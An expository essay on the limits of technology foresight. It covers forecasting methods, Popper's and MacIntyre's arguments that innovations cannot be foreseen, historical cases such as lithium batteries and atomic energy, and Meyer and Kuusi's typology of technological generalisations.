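# The limits of technology foresight: can an innovation be known before it is made?

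## What technology foresight tries to predict

Technology foresight is the organised attempt to explore which technologies may emerge, usually over the next 10 to 30 years, and what they may change. Governments use it to choose which research to fund, and companies to choose which products to develop. Physics World's *Living with foresight* (1998) describes a typical national exercise, in which the organisers divide the economy into about 15 sectors and appoint a panel of experts for each. The panels consider the likely social and market trends of the next 10 to 20 years and then ask which advances in science and technology would meet the needs those trends create.

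Technology foresight grew out of military planning. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) cites *Toward New Horizons* as an early case. This 1945 report for the US Army Air Forces reviewed wartime technology and suggested what research should come next. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force, developed several methods that are still in use. Japan began regular national surveys in the early 1970s, and Germany, the United Kingdom, France and South Korea followed in the 1990s.

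Technology foresight assumes that people can say something useful about technologies that do not yet exist. According to an argument that goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, they cannot, because knowing an innovation in advance would mean already having it. Whether this objection applies to a forecast depends on what the forecaster claims to know.

### Inventions, innovations and breakthroughs

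An invention is a working idea that nobody has put to use yet, while an innovation is a new technique or product that works and that people use. Economists often define innovation more broadly. *Governing policy processes and foresight* (Havas, 2011) quotes Giovanni Dosi, who applies the term to the whole process from search and experiment to imitation and adoption, and includes new forms of organisation. The narrower sense is more useful for judging predictions, because anyone can check whether a product reached its users.

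A breakthrough is an innovation that removes an obstacle that steady improvement of existing methods could not. The electron microscope is an example. The wavelength of visible light limits what an optical microscope can resolve, however well its makers grind the lenses. Using electrons instead of light raised resolving power by a factor of a thousand or more, according to *Technological Forecasting* (Gonod, 1990), a study for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization.

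A generic technology is one that many sectors can use, such as lasers, batteries or machine learning. A closely related term is "enabling technology". A 1994 review by Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines covered more than 1,500 forecasts from 54 fields. Mulder reprints it in *Technology & the Future*, a reader for engineering students at Delft. Four enabling technologies recurred in the forecasts: information technology, genetics, materials and energy. The reviewers used the term only for technologies that bring basic changes to areas far from their first use, as electric light did when it changed how people used the night.

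### Four questions in one forecast

Suppose that somebody had written in 1970 that a light, rechargeable lithium battery would be on sale by 1990 and that electric cars would run on it. The sentence reads like a single prediction, but it answers, or passes over, four separate questions:

- *What* will the innovation be? Which materials, in which arrangement, will make the battery work?
- *Whether* anyone will reach the stated goal, in this case a rechargeable battery much lighter than a lead-acid one that holds the same energy.
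- *When* will they reach it?
- With what *effects*? Who will use the battery, for what, and what will change as a result?

In 1970 the goal was a rechargeable battery that stored more energy per kilogram than the lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries in common use. Lithium is the lightest metal and gives up its electrons very readily, so chemists could calculate that a lithium cell might store far more. Companies were already developing single-use lithium cells. The one serious known obstacle was that lithium metal grows back unevenly during recharging, forming needles that can pierce the cell and short-circuit it. An informed observer therefore had grounds for a cautious yes on *whether* a rechargeable lithium battery would be made.

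Predicting *what* the battery would be was much harder. In the design that eventually succeeded, both electrodes are solid host materials, not lithium metal, and they keep their structure as lithium ions move in and out. Chemists in 1970 knew that some layered solids take up foreign atoms in this way, but had not yet used them to make a practical rechargeable battery. Stanley Whittingham, at the oil company Exxon, used titanium disulphide as the host in the positive electrode during the 1970s. John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported in 1980 that lithium cobalt oxide gave a higher voltage. In 1985 Akira Yoshino, at the Japanese chemical company Asahi Kasei, replaced the lithium metal in the negative electrode with a carbon host, which greatly reduced the danger from the needles. An observer in 1970 could have correctly predicted that somebody would get round the needles without knowing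 any of these details, but one who could name the materials and their arrangement would already have done most of the work of inventing the battery.

Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, but the chemistry of 1970 did not determine that date. The oil crisis of 1973 raised interest in electric vehicles, Exxon later gave up its battery programme, and demand from makers of camcorders and other portable electronics made commercial production worthwhile. A forecaster could have been right about lithium and still wrong about the date by a decade in either direction.

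Someone predicting the battery's *effects* in 1970 would most obviously have imagined the electric car. But camcorders, laptops and mobile phones came first, and electric cars reached a mass market only some two decades after Sony's battery, once prices had fallen steeply. Nobody in 1970 could have predicted the smartphone from even a complete drawing of the battery, because smartphones also needed advances in chips, screens and radio networks.

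Gonod discusses a case that shows the same separation. In 1986 Alex Müller and Georg Bednorz, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, discovered ceramics that lose all electrical resistance at temperatures well above the previous record. Gonod judges that the discovery was "not improbable", since physicists knew the principle of superconductivity and had research programmes under way. But neither its date nor the theoretical puzzle it created was predictable. Many physicists then drew hasty conclusions about applications and had to moderate them once the excitement passed.

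Gonod also ranks technologies by how well anyone can forecast them. He considers new scientific principles unforecastable. The development of existing processes is more predictable, because engineers can keep recombining known principles for a long time without new science. He says that nobody foresaw the transistor, the microprocessor or the laser, and that buying large centralised computer systems therefore looked rational until microprocessors made them obsolete. The claim is sweeping, and the laser is an awkward example because Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published its principle in 1958, two years before Theodore Maiman built one. Whether that counts as foresight or as the first half of the invention depends on how much detail a forecast must give about *what* will be invented.

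Knowing what a device will be is also not enough to predict its effects. Mulder gives the example of the contraceptive pill. Its first-order effect was more convenient contraception, which led to greater sexual freedom, then a rise in venereal disease, and then a return to the condom. Forecasters can also miss the conditions a technology will face. Concorde's builders proved that supersonic passenger flight was possible, but wide-body aircraft made cheap travel viable, oil prices rose, and airports were reluctant to grant landing rights. Mulder thinks forecasters could have foreseen all of this had they looked beyond the engineering, but it is easier to identify each factor afterwards than to predict the whole combination.

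A forecaster can predict whether a goal will be reached without predicting what invention will reach it, because a goal stated as a level of performance leaves the means open. Predicting a date, however, presupposes that someone will reach the goal. A forecaster can also consider effects conditionally, by asking what a battery of a given weight and price would change, without knowing how it works or when it will arrive.

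### How the main methods work

The best-known method is the Delphi survey, a questionnaire that a panel of experts answers in several rounds. The organisers write a list of statements about future developments and ask each expert to judge them anonymously, which keeps rank and rhetoric from deciding the outcome. After each round they circulate a summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts may revise their views. *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation* (Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and Ilevbare, 2023) describes a recent South Korean exercise that looked ahead to 2045. Its organisers drew up a list of 241 future technologies, including a power system that combines a hydrogen fuel cell with a gas turbine. They then asked experts how important each technology was, in which year it would be realised, and what government policies it needed. In the first round 2,147 experts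 replied, and in the second 1,617 did. Any prediction of which technologies would emerge was therefore already in the list before the experts estimated when. Experts also tend to be optimistic about their own fields, which is one reason organisers try to recruit a mixed panel.

Horizon scanning is a search for novelty. Analysts look through patents, scientific papers, news and conference reports for weak signals, which are early and uncertain signs of a development that may later matter. They then assess which signals deserve attention. This method comes closest to predicting *what* will emerge, but it works only on things that somebody has already begun. Mulder also notes that automated searches of such databases detect trends well but reveal very little about what the trends mean.

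A roadmap is a chart with time along one axis and layers stacked along the other. The top layer shows the reasons for acting, such as market needs or missions. The middle layer shows the products or systems that would serve those needs or missions, and the bottom layer shows the technologies and resources required to build them. NASA drew up 20-year roadmaps for 14 technology areas. Its planners compared present capabilities with what each planned mission would need and listed candidate technologies to close the gap. Roadmapping starts from a goal and reasons backwards. It helps coordinate people who already have some idea of how to reach the goal, and they must revise the roadmap regularly as assumptions fail.

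Trend extrapolation extends the past curve of a measured quantity, such as the cost of a battery or the number of transistors on a chip, into the future. The method is attractive because forecasters can use it without saying how engineers will achieve the next improvement, but for the same reason its forecasts do not describe the inventions involved.

Scenarios describe several plausible futures that differ in important respects. A planning team might imagine one world with cheap oil and another with strict limits on emissions, and test whether a proposed investment in batteries would make sense in both. The team need not decide which world is more likely. Planners therefore use scenarios mainly to think through a technology's *effects* and the conditions under which it would succeed.

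### From forecasting to foresight

Several of these methods were first called forecasting. A forecast usually states what a technology will be able to do and by what date. Penn State's *Technological Forecasting*, a course text for project managers, defines forecasting as predicting "future characteristics and timing". Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024), in *Foresight*, trace how a second approach developed alongside it. From the 1950s to the 1970s, most practitioners tried to predict a single future. From the 1960s onwards, others described several possible futures and asked what each implied for present decisions. After 1992 "foresight" became the more common name for this open-ended work. European researchers later agreed to keep the two terms separate, though people in many other parts of the world never did.

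Havas gives two reasons for preferring foresight. It lets planners prepare for more than one outcome. It can also reduce uncertainty directly, because companies, ministries and laboratories that agree on a vision may then help to bring it about. Coates, Mahaffie and Hines go further and say that the most important test of a forecast is whether it pushes developments in a useful direction, regardless of its accuracy.

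Foresight still involves prediction despite the change of name. The South Korean experts still had to give a year for each of 241 technologies, and scenarios still depend on a judgement about what is plausible. But an exercise may also be worthwhile because it brings the right people together, even if every date in it proves wrong. Doubts about foreknowledge therefore apply much more to the claims in a foresight exercise than to its value for planning.

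### Risk and uncertainty

The case for exploring several futures rests on a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, the odds are known, either from the set-up, as with a fair die, or from records of many similar cases, as with house fires. An insurer cannot predict which house will burn but can estimate how many will and set a premium accordingly. Under uncertainty, there is no such basis for calculating the odds, because the situation is too unlike others to be grouped with them. Knight thought that most important business decisions involved uncertainty, and he explained profit as the reward for bearing it, since nobody could insure against it.

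Havas quotes two reasons Dosi gives for treating innovation as uncertain. Innovators face "techno-economic problems whose solution procedures are unknown", and they cannot trace precisely which consequences will follow from which actions. These reasons correspond to the questions of *what* and *effects*. Havas concludes that extrapolating known trends has limited use, since most technological and business trends can change radically within 10 to 15 years. He exempts some, including population trends, which he thinks hold for 40 or 50 years, and he grants that the pace of change differs between periods and countries. His warning is therefore a general one, and judging how long a particular trend will last still requires evidence.

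In a well-known reply to Knight, Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, who developed the theory of personal probability, held that a person can always state the odds at which they would accept a bet, even on an event without precedent. A chemist in 1970 could have given odds that a rechargeable lithium battery would be on sale by 2000, and a forecaster who makes many such bets can learn from the results whether the odds were good. This reply is much more convincing for predicting *whether* and *when* an innovation will appear, where the outcome can be clearly described in advance, than for predicting *what* it will be. A person can bet only on possibilities that somebody has listed, and in 1970 a battery with carbon on one side and lithium cobalt oxide on the other would have fallen, at best, under "some other design".

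## The argument that an innovation cannot be known in advance

A bet on an innovation needs a description of what would count as winning. According to a long-standing argument, nobody can write that description in time, because anyone who could describe a new invention properly would already have invented it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To foresee an innovation, a forecaster must describe it well enough to recognise it when it appears.
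2. To describe a new technique or product that well is already to have the idea of it.
3. An idea that somebody already has is no longer in the future.
4. Therefore nobody can foresee an innovation while it is still in the future.

On this view, no innovation can be known before it is made, however good the forecasting method. Critics of foresight more often complain that forecasters are biased or careless, but training might correct those faults.

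### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The best-known version of this argument comes from Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked what he called historicism, the attempt to predict the course of history from laws or patterns that supposedly govern it. One of his main examples was Marx's theory that capitalism must break down and give way to socialism.

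*Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”* (McDonough, 2021) sets out the five steps to which Popper reduced his case in the preface. The first two are that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and that the historicists' whole aim is misguided. He thought the second step convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, people cannot know today what they will learn only tomorrow.

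McDonough illustrates the claim with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and managing land. Later inventions helped make his forecast wrong even though it was about food and population, so Popper's argument bears on many forecasts that never mention technology. A forecast can even supply the knowledge that makes it wrong. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn which weaknesses he expected to destroy their system, and change their practices.

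Popper accepted that some social prediction is possible. An economist, for example, can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and Popper used such predictions to test theories. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as saying that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. A forecast of next year's school enrolment is fairly safe, because no discovery is likely to change the number of six-year-olds by then.

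Popper also admitted that his remark about today and tomorrow was not a logical proof. He published a proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Suppose a computer holds a complete description of itself and its surroundings, and at noon somebody asks it which result it will reach at one o'clock. To answer, it must calculate everything it will do in the meantime, including the calculation of the answer. Popper argued that it can finish only when the event has happened, which is too late for a prediction. If it printed the result at half past twelve, it would have reached the result then rather than at one o'clock. Popper extended the proof to societies of scientists who exchange results, treating each society as one large predictor.

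### MacIntyre and the wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre told the argument as a story in *After Virtue* (1981) and credited the example to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first speaker struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future because the speaker has just invented it by describing it. MacIntyre concludes that people cannot predict any invention that consists mainly of a radically new concept, because predicting it would require them to work out the concept now.

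MacIntyre limits his argument to "radically new" concepts because many new ideas are combinations of old ones. Anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can think of a flying machine, so Jules Verne's flying machines are no counterexample. But this restriction also excludes much technology. The lithium-ion battery, for example, combined kinds of material that chemists already knew in 1970. He gives no test for telling a radically new concept from a new combination, and even the wheel might count as a combination of a rolling log and a fixed pole.

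A new combination can still be very hard to predict because there are so many possibilities. Three components chosen from a hundred candidate materials give 161,700 possible sets, before counting different proportions or arrangements. Faster experiments or better theory can make the search easier, whereas no experiment could help with a prediction that was logically impossible.

MacIntyre also limits the argument to prediction on rational grounds. He does not deny that people make lucky guesses, or that somebody can later read the aeroplane into the sayings of Mother Shipton, a legendary sixteenth-century English prophetess. McDonough similarly argues that Popper refutes Marx, who claimed to be doing science, but not Oswald Spengler, who claimed to grasp the destiny of civilisations by intuition. This exception for intuition is of little use to a foresight panel, which has to give reasons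 for its forecasts.

MacIntyre's second argument for his conclusion comes from mathematical logic. In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether the system contains a proof of it. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could pick out even some of the unproved statements that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This does not follow, because Church excluded only a procedure that is right about every statement. A program could still be right about many of them, and mathematicians often have good reasons to expect a proof before anyone has found it.

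MacIntyre's own example is Alan Turing's 1936 theorem, which underlies much of computer science and which MacIntyre says nobody could rationally have predicted. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had published the problem Turing solved, which was to find a general procedure for deciding whether a statement of logic is valid. A mathematician in 1930 could reasonably have expected somebody to settle the problem, but could not have described the imaginary machine, which turned out to matter more than the answer, that Turing devised to show that no such procedure exists.

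Neither Popper nor MacIntyre thinks innovations are inexplicable. Historians can often say afterwards why a discovery happened, and MacIntyre thinks researchers have good explanations of why some periods produce more discoveries than others. A university teaching outline, *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, lists things MacIntyre regards as predictable, including behaviour people schedule, statistical regularities, and the regular workings of nature.

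### Possibilities that nobody has conceived

The physicist David Deutsch develops Popper's position in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) by separating prediction from prophecy. He defines a prediction as a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy as a claim about something nobody can yet know, because it depends on knowledge that people have not yet created. An astronomer can predict the next eclipse, but someone who announces what physics will look like in a century is prophesying, however learned they are. Deutsch remarks that people in 1900 did not consider the internet or nuclear power unlikely, because they had not conceived of either.

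Deutsch thinks that prophecy also tends towards pessimism, since forecasters can see present problems but not the solutions that people will later find. Malthus is a good example. Overly optimistic forecasts are just as easy to find, because people can also fail to foresee the obstacles that will hold a technology back, as the builders of Concorde did.

No human discovery will change the date of an eclipse, but a forecast of oil demand in 2050 depends partly on vehicles and fuels that engineers have not yet designed. Piirainen and Gonzalez (2015), in *Theory of and within foresight*, reach a related conclusion from David Hume's point that past regularity does not guarantee future regularity. Extrapolation succeeds only if the forecaster knows the underlying causes and they stay the same for the whole period. Foresight therefore yields knowledge that is at best probabilistic and depends on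 its assumptions. Hume's doubt applies to every prediction from experience, including tomorrow's sunrise, while Popper and Deutsch give a reason to expect the causes to change in human affairs in particular, because people learn new things.

In *Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future* (2022), the Finnish philosopher Veli Virmajoki examines the limits on people's ability to conceive of future possibilities and reason about them. Using three cases from the philosophy of science, Virmajoki argues that people often cannot conceive of alternatives that matter, and that they discover these limits only through careful investigation.

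*Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future. Part 1* draws one case from the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who argued in 2006 from the history of science that researchers have repeatedly overlooked theories that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. In one of his examples, Charles Darwin explained heredity by supposing that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. It does not seem to have occurred to him that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both developed from the same line of reproductive cells, with no particles from the rest of the body.

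Popper's wheel shows why nobody can put a new idea on a list of future inventions. Virmajoki's argument is about the people who use the list. A foresight team that has written four scenarios cannot tell from the scenarios alone whether it has left out the one that will matter. It can include "something else" and give it a probability, but it cannot plan in detail for a possibility it cannot describe. Because this argument rests on past cases, its strength can differ between fields. People may have missed many possibilities in the theory of heredity and far fewer in the design of bridges.

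Foresight researchers can accept much of this argument without giving up their work. In *Expertise in the Future Use of Generic Technologies*, the Finnish futures researcher Osmo Kuusi (1999) criticizes the national Delphi surveys held in Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Austria during the 1990s. He responds by proposing a firmer theoretical basis for such surveys and a version of the method called the Argument Delphi.

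### Whether a rough description is enough

The premise that a forecaster must describe an innovation well enough to recognise it does not specify how much detail is needed. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. They would have recognised one, since they expected a device that showed moving pictures of distant events. In 1908 the Scottish engineer Alan Campbell-Swinton was more specific, proposing in a letter to *Nature* that both the camera and the receiver should use cathode-ray tubes. He had no working apparatus, but later electronic television used such tubes for both.

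A defender of the argument can reply that the early prophets of television described a wish to see distant events rather than an innovation. That wish is as old as stories about magic mirrors. Campbell-Swinton's proposal was much more specific, but it was more than a prediction because it contributed part of the invention.

This reply uses the word "describe" in two senses. Describing an innovation can mean saying what it will do. Forecasters can often do this, and can recognise the device when it arrives, without having the idea of how it works. Describing it can also mean saying how it is built. Anyone who can do that has the idea, but nobody needs that much detail to recognise a television. The argument is valid only if "describe" has the same meaning throughout, and with either meaning one of its premises is doubtful. It is still defensible as the narrower claim that nobody can say in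 advance how a new kind of device will work without doing a large part of the inventor's job.

Some innovations cannot be described in advance, even roughly, because nobody has yet thought of what they will do. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, he was experimenting with electrical discharges in glass tubes, and doctors had not been asking for photographs of the bones inside a living hand. Physicians surveyed in 1890 might have wished for better ways to locate a bullet, but they would not have suggested radiography as an item for experts to vote on.

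### Ideas that come before devices

The argument also assumes that once somebody has the idea, the innovation is no longer in the future. Arthur C. Clarke's plan for communications satellites is a counterexample. In October 1945 he proposed putting three radio relay stations in orbit at a height of about 36,000 kilometres, where each would circle the Earth once a day and so stay above the same point on the equator. His description was good enough for anyone to recognise the result, but the first geostationary communications satellite, Syncom 3, did not reach orbit until 1964.

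Defenders of the argument can say that Clarke had invented the communications satellite and that engineers then developed it. But this reply makes the conclusion less alarming for foresight, because decades of development may separate an idea from its use. Forecasters can study that development, and horizon scanning depends on the interval.

Clarke had a good idea, but he imagined stations with crews and did not foresee that transistors and solar cells would allow small unmanned satellites to do the work. The wheel is a misleading example because it is so simple. Someone who has described a rim, a hub and an axle has done most of the intellectual work, although a carpenter must still make the hub and axle fit closely enough to turn without jamming. With a modern drug or computer chip, by contrast, most of the new knowledge comes from development. A forecaster who knows the founding idea may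 therefore still not know many of the later inventions on which success depends.

### Predicting somebody else's discovery

A discovery that one person has yet to make may already be known to another. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method of encryption in which the sender needs no secret key, but GCHQ did not make it public. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially the same method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977, and it became known as RSA after their initials. In 1975 a colleague of Cocks could have predicted that academics would discover the method, and could have described it in full, including the equations.

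Popper's proof does not rule out such a prediction, because it concerns a predictor's own results. He replies by treating a whole society as the predictor. If "society" includes GCHQ, then society already had the method in 1973, and the colleague's prediction was about the spread of an existing idea. Popper can always count anyone who knows of an invention as part of the society, but then his conclusion applies only to ideas that nobody anywhere has yet had. Many practical questions are about something else, such as when a company will find out what a rival already knows.

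Peter Urbach, a philosopher of science at the London School of Economics, was among the critics who thought Popper had claimed too much. In a 1978 article, he asked whether *any* of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. One difficulty with the proof is that it rules out only a complete prediction of every result a predictor will reach. A forecaster can say that chemists will find a lighter battery within twenty years without simulating every thought those chemists will have, just as an insurer does not simulate every house fire. To refute historicism, Popper also needed to show that partial and probabilistic forecasts of knowledge are impossible, which the proof does not do.

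Mises Wire objects to the earlier and simpler step. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows any of it now, but the definition does not establish that there will be any. Mises Wire compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they do not know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions.

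It is necessarily true that if people first learn something tomorrow, they do not know it today. But it does not follow that they could not have learned it today. Sometimes they could have, for example when all the evidence for a discovery is already in published papers but nobody has put it together.

Mises Wire concedes that past generations failed to anticipate an enormous amount of knowledge, and that this will probably happen again. Most of Popper's practical warning therefore still holds, but as a generalisation from experience. Such a generalisation has exceptions and may hold more strongly in some cases than in others, so forecasters can ask in which fields, and over what periods, surprises have been frequent.

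### Atomic energy from Wells to Szilard

Atomic energy is a useful test case because a novelist, a leading physicist and an inventor made public or documented judgements about it before anyone knew how to release it.

At the start of the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, working in Montreal, found that radioactive elements change into other elements, and that a gram of radium gives off far more energy in the process than a gram of any fuel does when it burns. The energy emerged very slowly, and nobody knew how to speed it up. H. G. Wells used Soddy's popular book on the subject for his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). In the novel, a scientist learns in 1933 how to make heavy elements release their energy, atomic engines transform industry in the 1950s, and nations then destroy each other's cities with what Wells called atomic bombs.

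Wells was right that people would find a way to release the energy and that they would use it to bomb cities. He had rational grounds for the first forecast, since physicists had measured the energy and lacked only a means of releasing it. He was wrong about how the bombs would work. In the novel, airmen drop them by hand and the bombs go on exploding for weeks, because Wells imagined sped-up radioactive decay and knew nothing of a chain reaction. His date of 1933 for the discovery looks uncanny, but he had no basis for it. He also expected the war to bring about a world government.

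In September 1933 Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist in Britain, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because when John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium atoms in his laboratory the year before, by firing protons at them, the experiment used far more energy than it produced. A proton that hit a nucleus could release much more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed because protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other.

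Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read a newspaper report of the speech and was annoyed by it. He had read Wells's novel the year before. Within weeks he thought of using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons could double at each step. After eighty doublings there would be about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. A process that started with one neutron could therefore release energy on an industrial or military scale.

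*Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) recounts that Szilard filed a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and offered it to the British government to keep it secret, but the War Office turned him down. The Admiralty later accepted it. Szilard still did not know which element would work. He considered beryllium and later experimented with indium, without success. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent. That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Early in 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split, and physicists soon confirmed that the splitting released extra neutrons.

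Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but thought they had made elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in the same year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone took her seriously. Physicists failed to recognise fission in their results for more than four years because they lacked the concept. This is strong evidence that describing something and discovering it happen together.

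The same history counts against the claim that foresight is impossible. Knowledge of the bomb came in stages, and at each stage people could say something true about the next one. Soddy's measurements gave reason to expect a large source of energy, though no one knew how to release it. Szilard then proposed a chain reaction as the mechanism but had not identified a material that would sustain it. Once physicists had identified the material, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rarer form of uranium that splits most readily. They underestimated the amount considerably, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the bomb, and they warned of the radiation it would spread. They could predict the weapon in some detail five years before the first test because they had already worked out much of its design.

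Rutherford made a different kind of mistake. He knew that the existing method could not produce useful power from atoms, and he concluded that no method could. Deutsch's distinction applies to him as well as to enthusiasts, because "nobody will find a way" is also a claim about future knowledge. A forecaster has firm grounds for ruling something out when a law of nature forbids it, as with perpetual motion machines, but Rutherford knew of no law that forbade useful atomic power.

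People remember *The World Set Free* because part of it came true. Wells's other novels contain a time machine and a substance that blocks gravity, so this one case does not show that novelists forecast better than physicists.

### How far the argument applies to the four questions

The argument is strongest when applied to *what* an innovation will be. Anyone who had fully described a radically new concept such as the chain reaction in advance would already have discovered it. A new combination of familiar parts can in principle be fully described in advance, but doing so may require the same search that the inventor has to make. In both cases, forecasters can roughly describe the innovation by its function if somebody has already thought of that function.

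The argument does not settle *whether* people will reach a goal. Wells could expect atomic energy without knowing about neutrons, and an observer in 1970 could expect a better battery, because both goals could be stated in the language of the time and no known law ruled them out. But the argument gives reason to doubt a prediction that people will not reach a goal when the only evidence is that present methods fail.

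If an innovation cannot be known in advance, its date is difficult to predict, because the date depends on steps that nobody has yet identified. Szilard could not have said in 1934 whether he would need five years or fifty to find the right element, since he did not know whether it existed. Forecasters may still estimate dates from a field's past rate of results without knowing what the next result will be. MacIntyre's own remark that researchers can explain the frequency of discoveries allows for such estimates, although explaining a past rate is easier than showing that it will continue.

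The effects of a new technology depend on the other innovations and events around it. Virmajoki and Laakkonen argue that if the atomic bomb had arrived in the early 1930s, during the Great Depression and as extremist movements were gaining power, the following decades would have looked drastically different, though they do not claim to know what would have happened. Someone with the complete design of the bomb in 1930 could have calculated what it would do to a city, but not which governments would own it or how they would use it. Wells imagined airmen dropping atomic bombs by hand, and he could hardly have worked out the politics of nuclear deterrence, which came to depend on ballistic missiles, radar and computers.

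## How foresight reasons from existing technologies to promising ones

Wells reasoned from measurements of radium, and Szilard from a particle that Chadwick had already discovered. Foresight panels work in much the same way. Somebody notices a thing that works and infers that something similar may work too. Osmo Kuusi developed a model of this reasoning with Martin Meyer, an innovation researcher at the University of Sussex. In their 2002 paper *Technological generalizations and leitbilder*, they proposed that the statements Delphi experts vote on are generalisations from existing technologies.

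The two authors' model sorts expectations by how much support existing technology gives them. Neither author claims that reasoning from existing technologies reveals an innovation before it is made, and neither concludes that foresight is useless.

### Techniques and targets

A technique is a way of making or designing something, and a target is the function or product that people achieve with it. Either is realised if somebody has already achieved it, or promising if nobody has yet but people think they can. For a chemist in 1970, the single-use lithium cell was a realised target and the light rechargeable lithium battery a promising one. Storing lithium inside a layered solid was a promising technique.

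A technological generalisation is an inference from a perceived similarity to a promising technique or target. Meyer and Kuusi (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, say that technical experts judge whether techniques are similar, meaning that one could replace the other in reaching a given target, while users judge whether targets are similar. A commuter may regard a petrol car and an electric car as similar because both get people to work, although an engineer would find that they have few parts in common.

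Every generalisation ends at a promising technique or a promising target. It can start from any of the other three categories, so there are six types of generalisation.

| Type | From | To | Example | Who judges similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Realised technique | Promising technique | One virus can carry a gene into a bacterium, so a similar virus may do it too | Technical experts |
| 2 | Realised technique | Promising target | The same method may carry a gene into a different bacterium | Experts and users |
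| 3 | Realised target | Promising technique | Living things assemble intricate materials, so chemists may find a way to make such materials assemble themselves | Experts and users |
| 4 | Promising target | Promising technique | A permanent colony on the Moon might make new ways of producing solar power there possible | Experts and users |
| 5 | Promising technique | Promising target | Very cheap energy might provide plentiful fresh water from the sea | Experts and users |
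| 6 | Realised target | Promising target | Fission power followed the fission bomb, so fusion power may follow the fusion bomb | Users |

### Why some inferences have better grounds than others

Some viruses infect bacteria by attaching to the cell and injecting their genetic material, and biologists can load such a virus with a gene of their choice. Once one virus has delivered a gene, an expert has good reason to think that a closely related virus could do so too. Meyer and Kuusi say that a type 1 inference faces no fundamental technical problem from the standpoint of the field and only takes some effort.

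For a transfer to a different bacterium (type 2), an expert has to judge whether the virus can attach to the new cell, since many viruses bind only to certain surface molecules. The customer also has to decide whether the result is worth having. A drug company that welcomes a modified bacterium in a sealed tank may refuse one meant for release on farmland. Meyer and Kuusi point out that a customer may find the second transfer irrelevant or even unethical, however similar the two look to a biologist.

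In a type 3 inference, people know that a result is possible and look for another way to get it. Meyer and Kuusi's example is biomimetics, which tries to copy methods found in nature. Organisms build materials such as bone and shell by self-organisation, in which molecules arrange themselves. Chemists know the basic principles and have managed parts of the process, such as letting organic molecules form a template and then depositing a mineral on it. They can therefore make reasonable guesses about what a complete technique would require.

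Meyer and Kuusi consider these three types relatively well grounded because each starts from something that exists. The support for type 3 is weaker than their ranking suggests. A realised target proves that at least one route to it exists, but it does not show that people can find another. Birds were good evidence that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but a poor guide to the design of a flying machine. Many inventors concluded from them that they should build flapping wings, but the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903 with fixed wings and propellers. Biomimetics also does not strictly fit the model's definition of realised targets as the properties or functions of existing artefacts, because natural objects such as seashells are not artefacts.

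Inferences of types 4 and 5 start from something that does not yet exist, which must first come about and then lead to the expected result. If experts give a new technique a 60 per cent chance of working, and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the product they have in mind if it does work, the chance of getting the product by that route is only 30 per cent. Meyer and Kuusi say these inferences rest on possible social developments or weak scientific signals. For example, nobody will perfect a solar plant for a lunar colony unless governments or companies first decide to build the colony.

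In a type 6 inference, people who have obtained one product expect to obtain another that they see as similar, even if no technical expert agrees that the two work in at all similar ways. For this reason, Meyer and Kuusi call many such inferences irrational.

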